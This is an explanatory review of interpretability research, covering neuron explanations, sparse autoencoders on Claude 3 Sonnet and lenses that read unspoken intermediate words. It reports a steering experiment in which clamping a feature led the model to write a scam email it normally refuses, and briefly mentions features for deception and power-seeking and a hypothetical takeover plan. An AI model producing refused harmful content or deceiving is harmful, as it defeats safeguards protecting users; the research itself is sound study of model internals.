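1. GPT-4 receives excerpts of text with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation of what activates the neuron.
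2. GPT-4 then receives only the explanation and some text, and predicts the activation on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Suppose a neuron's real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 4, and GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation is 0.87. Its square is 0.76, so the predictions account for 76% of the variation, even though GPT-4 predicts 0 for the fourth token, where the real activation is 4.

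Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, had explanations that accounted for more than half of the variation in their activations. A neuron may score low because it has no simple meaning, because GPT-4 missed the meaning, or because GPT-4 found the right meaning but predicted the activations badly. The 1.7% therefore depends on both the neurons and the method, so it is not a reliable estimate of the share of neurons that have a meaning.

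The method improved quickly. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) published descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, written by a model with only 8 billion parameters. The descriptions were about as good as a human expert's on automated measures. That comparison doesn't show how many neurons have a single meaning, because an expert's description of a polysemantic neuron may also be poor.

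### Cammarata's reinterpretation

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata disputes the whole explanation by superposition. He had worked on the 2023 project at OpenAI and was by then at the interpretability company Goodfire. His working hypothesis is that most of the apparent disorder comes from poor tools and flaws in early network designs.

According to the Hindustan Times, Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. If the judgements are right, the share across the whole model should be within about four percentage points of that. The increase from 1.7% does not measure progress, because the 2023 study used a different test. It required an explanation to predict more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. A neuron with one main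 meaning, clear whenever it is strongly active, can still fail that test if most of the variation is in its weaker activations.

His best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One of its neurons responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata and other researchers had long used it to illustrate polysemanticity. He now thinks these pictures share a pointed V shape. The neuron also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, on Head Topics, he revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

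The dobermann is the most useful of these cases because a neuron for animal faces should respond to it, while a neuron for pointed shapes need not. V shapes that aren't part of an object would be a stricter test, because we wouldn't expect a neuron that merely combined cats and cars to respond to them.

Cammarata explains many remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires related meanings one after another during training. One language neuron responded first to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Superposition would instead group unrelated things because they rarely occur together. Either process could give a neuron the same meanings, but saved copies of the network from different stages of training would help to show which one did.

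He also reports that almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, whereas 99% to 100% were in versions with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data. Because the size was the same, a shortage of neurons could not explain the difference. If the result holds up, it is good evidence that design flaws made many of that layer's neurons hard to interpret.

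### How broad a label can be

A broad enough label fits almost any neuron. Suppose a neuron is active on 1% of tokens, and a proposed label covers those tokens and 19% of the rest. The label fits every example that activates the neuron, but the neuron is active on only about one in twenty of the tokens the label covers. A researcher who looked only at the strongest activations would never discover this, because it shows up only in examples that fit the label and leave the neuron inactive.

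Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning. Several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to him, IBTimes UK reports in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. The dispute is partly about what polysemanticity is. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata calling it "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron", meaning that nobody has found a good explanation yet. On this view, no single neuron could refute him, because someone might always find a better explanation later.

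Some of his readings are easier to check. One neuron in a large language model responded mainly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to strings in web addresses that looked random. When he decoded the strings, he found words containing "pr". Anyone can repeat the decoding, and he did not have to broaden the label to include these strings.

Nanda also objects that even if every label were correct, researchers might understand only part of what a neuron does. In his example, as the Hindustan Times reports it, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, so nobody can check even all the pairs. Cammarata expects understanding to get easier as more of the network is explained, because each neuron's explanation has to fit those of its neighbours. That seems plausible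 for ordinary computations, but a rare combination might never occur in the text that researchers used to explain the neurons.

### Tests on newer models

Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a much newer language model, have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Neurons in such models multiply two numbers, a gate and a second value, so their activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign can have its own meaning. A neuron with two unrelated meanings, one for each sign, would count as two poles with one main job each. The 90% therefore can't be compared directly with the 70% for GPT-2 XL, where activations hardly ever go far below zero. Mowshowitz also warns against reading the figures as a rise from 1.7% to 90%.

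A technical companion to the essay followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, divide a neuron's activity into modes, each a group of contexts in which it does the same job, and evaluate written descriptions in four ways:

- detection, which in its usual form asks a judge to pick out the texts that activate the neuron;
- classification of the neuron's modes;
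- simulation of its activations, as in the 2023 study;
- synthesis of new inputs that should activate it.

They also compare neurons with random directions, an important control because combinations of neurons in BERT could also seem to have a meaning. One of their neurons responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado", so one person might count two meanings and another only one.

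The companion study also tested whether weak activations matter. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 activations in the chosen MLPs and set the rest to zero. They did not change the one MLP that processes every token. The loss, which measures prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that descriptions based on strong activations miss little of what matters on average, although an average can hide large errors on rare inputs.

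*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, extended this test to 23 open models. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because the larger models have so many more neurons. So even if each neuron is easier to understand in a large model, a full account of one prediction is much longer.

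The choice of text also remains a problem. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the companion study but notes that one purpose of this research is to anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. A description that works on ordinary text may not help there, and the experience with BERT gives some reason to doubt that it will.

### Tracing a computation through neurons

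Because so many neurons seemed unreadable, researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which learn a set of directions to use in place of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether neurons are worse than these directions for tracing how a model reaches an answer. The researchers looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that account for a particular behaviour.

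Their main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The measure m is the difference between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb. To test a circuit, the researchers replaced every unit outside it with its average activation and computed

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(full model) − m(none))

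where "none" means that all units have their average values. If the full model has an m of 5, the circuit alone 4.8 and the averages 1, faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. The researchers also did the reverse, averaging the units in the circuit and keeping the rest, which should destroy the preference if the circuit is complete.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, and circuits made from sparse autoencoders were no smaller. Two changes explain why this result differs from earlier comparisons. Earlier studies had used the outputs of each MLP, in which a matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Using the activations before this mixing made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. Arora and colleagues also estimated each unit's influence more accurately, which removed the remaining difference in size between neuron circuits and autoencoder circuits.

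The neurons in such a compact circuit need not have one meaning each, because a polysemantic neuron can have the same function throughout a set of similar sentences. In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues also identified what some of the neurons contribute. They asked the model to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, and found small groups of neurons that represented the intermediate step from the city to its state. Changing these neurons' activations changed the model's answer.

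## Sparse autoencoders on Claude and other language models

The superposition hypothesis proposes that a language model stores more features than it has neurons. If so, neurons are the wrong units to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to find better ones. It learns, without labels, to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Barez and colleagues trace the mathematics to research on sparse coding in the 1990s.

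### The method

Let x be the activation vector at one position in a text. The encoder computes an activation for every item on the list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then multiplies each item's direction by its activation and adds up the results:

x̂ = W_dec f + c

The columns of W_dec are the directions d₁, d₂ and so on. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec, b and c, but not the language model, to minimise the average over many positions of

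‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises nonzero values in f, so that most of them are zero. It includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the values tiny and the directions very long.

Suppose we train an autoencoder on the earlier example of two neurons that stored three features in superposition. It has one item for each of the directions A (1, 0), B (−0.5, 0.87) and C (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same directions, b and c are zero, and λ is 0.1. If x is (1, 0), its projections onto these directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving (1, 0, 0). The reconstruction is exact, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.1.

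If A and B are both present, x is (0.5, 0.87) and the encoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). The reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43), with a squared error of 0.25 and a total loss of 0.35. Activations of (1, 1, 0) would reconstruct x exactly and reduce the loss to 0.2, so training would change the encoder. But a fourth item with the direction (0.5, 0.87) could reconstruct x exactly on its own, with a loss of 0.1. The penalty therefore favours an item for the combination if A and B often occur together, even when the model represents them separately.

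The penalty also makes activations too small. Suppose x lies two units along an item's direction. The loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 2 − λ/2, or 1.95 here instead of the correct 2. Many newer autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations, a design called TopK.

Researchers usually call the items features. That name assumes that each item corresponds to a property the model represents, which has to be tested.

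### Labels and steering

Millions of features are too many for people to label by hand, so a language model labels them and tests the labels, much as GPT-4 did for the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

Researchers steer the model by fixing an item's activation at a chosen value while the model runs. Changing the activation from fᵢ to v adds (v − fᵢ)dᵢ to the reconstruction. This is the same kind of intervention as adding a smile direction to a face, except that the direction comes from the list instead of from labelled examples.

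### Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known application is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which studied Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The team had earlier applied the method to a one-layer transformer, and it was unclear whether it would work on a large one. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million items, on activations from halfway through the network, where they expected abstract features. On average, fewer than 300 items were active on a token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

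One feature in the largest autoencoder responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Almost all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge, and some weaker ones were on references to other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. It had the highest average activation of any feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text.

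To find a feature for unsafe code, the researchers looked for features that distinguished a few secure programs from a few vulnerable ones. The one they found also responded to pictures of people getting past security measures. Another feature responded to errors in code. It was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages and on a division by zero, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence. The label "typos" would therefore have been wrong, even though it fit the first examples.

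The steering experiments fixed items at multiples of the highest activation that the researchers had seen in their data:

| Item | Multiple of maximum | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | The model identifies itself as the bridge |
| Unsafe code | 5 | A C program reserves one byte too few for a string and never frees the memory |
| Errors in code | 3 | An invented error message follows correct code |
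| Errors in code | −5 | The model predicts what faulty code would have printed without the fault |
| Addition | 5 | A function that multiplies 1 by 2 is said to return 3 |
| Scam emails | 10 | The model writes a scam email that it normally refuses to write |
| Internal conflict | 2 | The model admits that it cannot forget a word on request |

The labels came only from the contexts in which the features were active, yet they predicted the effects of switching the features on elsewhere. This is good evidence that the directions are connected with these subjects, but weaker evidence about their normal role. Most of the settings are far outside the normal range, and negative settings never occur normally because an activation after ReLU can't be negative. The examples are also hand-picked, and the study gives no success rate.

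Switching off active items keeps the model closer to its normal operation. The researchers gave the model the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and set each active item to zero in turn. The five that most affected the answer "Sacramento" stood for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, his team. When the answer was instead the team's biggest rival, the items for California and Los Angeles had little effect. The Lakers item was only the 70th most active in the first sentence, so looking only at the most active items would have missed the intermediate steps. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and for some other prompts they found only items close to the input or the output.

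They also compared the items with neurons. For 82% of a random sample of items, no neuron in the earlier layers correlated above 0.3 with the item. Descriptions also predicted activations better for 100 random items than for 100 random neurons. This is compatible with Cammarata's later estimates for neurons, because many neurons can have a main meaning even if descriptions predict neurons' activations less well on average.

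### How much of Claude the list covered

Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a subject had its own feature depended mostly on how often it occurred in text. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million working features. A subject's chance of having its own feature passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of working features. An autoencoder would therefore need roughly a billion working features to have an even chance of representing a subject that occurs once in a billion tokens.

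A model may represent something even if the sparse autoencoder's dictionary has no item for it. For example, items for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City.

The features a sparse autoencoder learned also depended on how many it was built to learn. The smallest autoencoder had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. If the language model had a single fixed set of features, at most one of these divisions could be right.

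Templeton and colleagues think their list of features may be orders of magnitude short of complete, and that finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take more computing power than training the model did. A feature may also be spread over several layers, and they did not study the layers after the middle one. They could check that an item's subject was present when the item was active, but had no rigorous way to measure how often an item was inactive when its subject came up. The most fundamental limit was that they had no true list of features to compare theirs with. Training minimises error and the number of active items, and they could only hope that a good compromise between the two would be interpretable.

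"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports features for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, but warns against reading much into them. A model trained on stories about betrayal would probably represent betrayal, and a model can represent lies without telling them. The paper says it has not shown that any of these features is useful for safety.

### Autoencoders on random networks

Since there is no true list to compare them with, researchers judge autoencoders by indirect scores. One of the most common measures how well the descriptions of an autoencoder's items predict their activity. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this score against the untrained baseline. They trained TopK autoencoders, with 32 active items per token, on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters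 and on randomised versions of the same models. One version redrew every weight from a bell curve with the mean and spread of the original weights. Another kept the trained word vectors and redrew the rest. A third used the models' weights from before training.

A language model described 100 random items from each autoencoder. It was then given passages with some tokens marked, and judged from the description whether those tokens were the ones that activated the item. Chance performance is a score of 0.5. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, but in the smallest models the randomised versions scored noticeably lower. As a control, the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, so that the network's input carried no information about which word it was. The scores then fell almost to chance.

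The control suggests an explanation for the high scores. A random network's activations still carry information about which word it received, and words are already sparse, since each occurs only occasionally. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that responds to a single word, such as *lion*. The description "the word *lion*" is correct and so scores well, even though the network has learned nothing.

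Heap and colleagues found a difference between the items from trained and randomised models that the score doesn't measure. They looked at how widely each item's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models it stayed low, with items active on one or a few tokens.

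The main defence of the method is that an average over randomly chosen features can be the same for two networks even if one has features that the other could not have. The addition feature in Claude responded to a function called "bar" when "bar" called another function that adds, but not when it called one that multiplies. It is hard to see how a network with random weights could produce that. Heap and colleagues agree that some features clearly come from learned computation, but they object to using the average as evidence for it. Individual features need their own tests, the first being whether the feature simply responds to a single word.

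### Two runs, two lists

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed. They compared two autoencoders by pairing their features one-to-one so that the average cosine similarity between partners was as high as possible. They did this once with encoder directions and once with decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

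Two sparse autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, each with 131,000 features, shared only 30% of them. Two trained on Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42%. When nine were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some unshared items were meaningful, although shared items had better descriptions on average. One unshared item responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its partner in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.10. Someone who had trained only the other autoencoder would probably have missed the item for country names.

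There are two possible explanations. The model may have far more features than either list can hold, so each run finds a different selection of real ones. Or there may be many equally useful ways to divide the same activations, just as San Francisco can be one item or eleven, with none of them uniquely correct. Under the first explanation, more seeds would help, because the runs should eventually find all the features. The number of unshared items did fall as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, but slowly, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero. That slightly favours the second explanation, though nine runs are too few to settle it.

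Variational autoencoders have a related problem, since equally good models can have different axes. Here the cause is partly different, because the loss has many local minima and each run may stop in a different one. Autoencoders trained with the penalty above agreed more across runs than TopK ones, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found over 90% of items shared. Agreement was lower for larger lists. Claude's autoencoders used the penalty but were very large, and Templeton and colleagues trained only one of each size, so their study doesn't show how many of the 34 million items would reappear in a second run.

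Paulo and Belrose conclude that the items are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. On this view, the Golden Gate Bridge item is still a real finding, because its direction responds to the bridge and changes the output accordingly, even if another run would not have found it. Claims that depend on the whole list become doubtful, such as the claim that a model has a certain number of features or that it has none for deception.

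### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each data point from about 20 of them. They set each autoencoder to use the correct total number of directions and the correct number active at once. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four autoencoders accounted for about 67% of the variation but found almost none of the true directions; one found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9% of the true directions.

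When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions. The bias towards common directions also fits the London boroughs result.

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some part stayed random:

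- In the frozen decoder version, the directions are random and never change.
- In the soft-frozen version, each direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- In the frozen encoder version, random weights determine what each item responds to, and training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

The tests used dictionaries of 73,728 items, about 160 of them active per token, for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Probing accuracy measures how well a probe can detect a concept, such as sentiment or profession, from the single most relevant item. The editing score comes from replacing some of the item activations for one city with those for another. If "Paris" receives the right activations from "Tokyo", the model should place Paris in Japan but still output French as its language. The score averages success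 at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving the others unchanged.

| Version (BatchTopK design) | Variation accounted for | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The interpretability score measures how well a language model can use a feature's description to identify which passages activate that feature. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one scored 0.88.

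In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues say the baselines match trained autoencoders, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen-decoder baseline and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline did that well on all three measures. Across all the layers, models and designs, the trained autoencoder was significantly better on reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30 and on editing in 20 of 30.

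Guessing gives a probing accuracy of 0.5. An edit that changes nothing should also score about 0.5, because it preserves all the other facts but never changes the chosen one. The frozen decoder's gain over 0.5 is 87% of the trained version's in probing but only about a quarter of it in editing. At a later layer of the same model, every version, including the trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51 for editing, so we can't learn anything about the frozen parts from that comparison.

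The soft-frozen version did best, but it is less random than its name suggests. A direction of length 1 that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can be written as

0.8 × (starting direction) + 0.6 × (any direction at right angles to it)

In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is almost at right angles to any given feature. An item that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature, which leaves considerable room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an item reaching an arbitrary feature is practically zero, but they count only directions that have a cosine of at least 0.8 with the random start. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of about 0.3 with the feature, probing scores fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing scores from 0.73 to 0.68, so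 most of the performance evidently does not depend on this freedom.

The descriptions are scored on when an item is active, which the encoder determines. The encoder trained freely in the soft-frozen version, so freezing it is a harder test of interpretability. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of the items scored above 0.7. That is still a striking share for random weights. With tens of thousands of random directions, some will match a recognisable subject by chance.

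"Match" is too strong a word, but a probing accuracy of 0.72 is still weak evidence of learned features when random directions give 0.69. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the scores, not of sparse autoencoders as such, and suggest that any new design should have to beat the frozen versions clearly.

### Simpler tools

Templeton and colleagues made a small test of whether a simpler method could replace their sparse autoencoder. They took the few examples that had led them to a feature, subtracted the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive ones, and tried to use the resulting direction instead. They could not interpret any of these directions from the passages that activated them, and most failed to steer the model as expected. The test favours the autoencoder, because with only a handful of examples, a difference of averages also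 picks up any unrelated differences between the positive and negative examples.

Korznikov and colleagues cite three studies from 2025 among the negative results on sparse autoencoders. AxBench, a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and others, reports that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders at steering. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Subhash Kantamneni and others, tested them as a basis for probes, and Korznikov and colleagues count it as evidence that the autoencoders generalise poorly. A Google DeepMind team that included Neel Nanda published negative results on practical tasks in March 2025 and announced that it would deprioritise research on sparse autoencoders.

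An autoencoder's features cannot add information to the model's activations, and a reconstruction that misses 15% or 35% of the variation has lost some. With enough labelled examples, a linear probe on the original activations can use all of that information, so a probe on the features can do better only if they present it in a form that needs fewer examples. Arora and colleagues also found that circuits of neurons were as small as circuits of autoencoder features when used to trace computations.

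A probe can only find properties that someone has thought to look for. The researchers at Anthropic had not planned to look for internal conflict when they asked the model to forget a word. They noticed the feature for it because it was active just before the answer. They also point to the first linear probes of Othello-GPT, which failed because of an assumption about colours that an autoencoder would not have made. However, a 2024 report by Robert Aizi, which Templeton and colleagues cite, found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9 of 180 board-state features in Othello-GPT. Sparse autoencoders may be most useful for suggesting what to look for, which a probe or an intervention can then test.

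### Items that are active much of the time

The units that a sparse autoencoder learns, called latents, are supposed to be rarely active, but some are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. These frequent latents have no obvious subject, and many researchers suspected that they were a by-product of training the autoencoder. To test this on Gemma 2 2B, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, deleted the directions of the frequent latents from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on the rest. It learned almost no frequent latents, but when they instead deleted the directions of equally many rare latents, the frequent ones appeared again. The frequent latents are therefore caused by something in the model's activations.

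Most of these items come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, because an activation after ReLU cannot be negative and a quantity that can be positive or negative therefore needs one item for each sign. Some pairs track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text, which a model needs to know at every token. One item near the output raises the probability of words that begin with R, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Another pair tracks the uncertainty of the model's next prediction. Removing one of these directions made the predictions less uncertain.

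One group of features is a problem for the practice of labelling. In a text about the sale of a casino, one feature of a pair was active on facts about the casino and its opposite on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and had a language model judge which of the two subjects the continuation was closer to. For the eleven pairs with the best results, the judge could not decide in 2% to 5% of cases when it compared the continuation with examples from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. The direction may mark whichever subject is current. If so, a fixed label would be wrong however many passages one collected, although the researchers can't rule out a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

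### Days on a circle

This work assumes that a feature is a direction and can be present to a greater or lesser degree. Some properties do not have that form. The usual example is the days of the week, which a language model may arrange in a circle, like the circle of months that Karkada and colleagues derived from word statistics. Paulo and Belrose cite Joshua Engels and others, who argued in 2024 that such features cannot be reduced to single directions. Templeton and colleagues also consider curved features quite plausible.

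If the seven days lie on a circle of radius 1, about 51 degrees apart, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), no single direction is enough to identify the day. For example, the projection onto (1, 0) is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday.

A sparse autoencoder can still reconstruct the circle, and in more than one way. Four items with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) are enough. Tuesday then activates two of them, at 0.62 and 0.78, which gives a penalty of 1.4 λ. Rotating all four together by any angle reconstructs the circle just as exactly, so two runs could easily end with different items. Paulo and Belrose suggest that curved features may explain part of the disagreement between seeds. With seven items, one for each day, only one has to be active at a time and the penalty falls to λ, so a long list will tend towards one item per day. Each item is easy to label,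 but the labels don't show the order of the week, which is preserved only in the angles between the directions.

If the property is continuous, such as the time of day, no particular number of items is correct. With n evenly spaced items and only one active at a time, the worst error is the sine of half the angle between neighbours, which falls from 0.43 for seven items to 0.11 for 28. A longer list therefore reconstructs the curve better by cutting it into shorter pieces, although the model's representation has not changed. This could explain some of the splitting in Claude's larger autoencoders, and one way to test it would be to check whether the narrower items lie along a curve.

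Steering also changes. The step from each day to the next is a rotation, so no fixed direction represents "one day later". Adding (−0.38, 0.78) moves Monday to Tuesday, but adding it to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is 1.8 units from the centre and well off the circle.

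## Claude's unspoken content: translating activations into words

The features in a sparse autoencoder need labels, which can be wrong. But a language model already has a way to translate vectors into words, because its last step turns an activation vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers can apply that step to activations from the middle of the network and read off words that the model may never write.

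### The logit lens

At the last layer, the model rescales its activation vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, W_U, which has one row per token. The results are scores called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same steps to the vector h from an earlier layer:

softmax(W_U norm(h))

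where norm is the rescaling. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "Mars" with the row (1, 0) and "red" with the row (0, 1), and ignore the rescaling. If h is (2, 1), the scores are 2 and 1, which gives "Mars" a probability of 73% and "red" 27%. If h is (1, 3) a few layers later, "red" has 88%.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, show a real case of this kind from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. The answer was "red", and the unspoken intermediate step was "Mars". The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in the first 58% of the network's layers, and "Mars" and then "red" in later layers.

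The logit lens works in later layers because each layer only adds to the vector, so the content there already lies roughly along the directions that the last step uses. Earlier layers may use other directions. In the two-token example, suppose the remaining layers swap the two coordinates. A vector of (1, 2) then leads to "Mars", but the logit lens gives "red".

The tuned lens, an earlier correction, trains a linear map for each layer to predict the model's final output. In the Mars example, its top word was "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. Such a map uses any early hint of the answer, so it tends to skip the intermediate step that researchers want to see.

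### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues instead measure what the later layers do to a small change in the vector. If h changes slightly at position t in a text, the final-layer vectors at t and at later positions change too. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change. They average it over positions and over 1,000 short texts,

J = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)], with t′ ≥ t

and then read the layer with

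softmax(W_U norm(J h))

In the two-token example, J swaps the coordinates and turns (1, 2) into (2, 1), so the Jacobian lens correctly gives "Mars".

The average is meant to remove the effects of any one text. For example, after a question about a capital city, strengthening the representation of France makes "Paris" more likely. Over many texts, such specific effects should largely cancel out, leaving the general tendency to mention France. The average also includes effects on later positions, so a word can appear in the readout long before the model might write it.

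The Jacobian lens found unspoken steps more often than the other two lenses on six sets of prompts where those steps were known, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets. It beat both even when averaged over only ten texts. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which is consistent with its purpose.

It also has limits. Its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It has one direction per token, so "prompt injection" can appear only as two separate words. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related.

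These directions outnumber the dimensions of the activation space, so every activation is a combination of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of combinations that use only a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. The J-space part of an activation is the J-space vector nearest to it. This part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations.

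### Counting to five

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. Its output, which Mint reproduces, was just the five number words. But the readouts from the middle layers contained "halfway" and "done", along with "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness". In the last few layers, the readouts switched to the next word of the output.

"Halfway" and "done" are more informative, because they appear in neither the prompt nor the output and depend on how far the count has got. The words about minds are weaker evidence, because one would expect them near the word "introspect" in text about an AI. In related experiments, merely mentioning a concept could also activate it almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. The readout therefore doesn't show that the model observed anything about its own states.

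Similar experiments with controls are more convincing. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the top word in several layers. Without such an instruction, the target words almost never appeared. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". The prompt mentions neither number, so its words can't have primed them. A concept was less present when the model was told to ignore it than when it was told to concentrate on it, but still much more present than with no instruction.

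### Swapping a word the model has not written

To test whether the model uses this content, the researchers exchanged one word's direction for another's. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to identify a spider, and "spider" duly appears in the middle layers. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the directions for "spider" and "ant". The researchers find the amounts c of each in the activation, and compute

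h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap leaves it with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" and changes nothing else. The swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, it produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate words took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so the model apparently used the animal before it had the number. This is evidence against another explanation, that the direction for "ant" already contains a little of "6" and the swap just inserts the answer. If that were so, swapping the answers directly should work in the same layers.

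In another test, the researchers found directions without the lens by averaging the activations for prompts that implied the same unspoken word. They then split each direction into its J-space part and the remainder.

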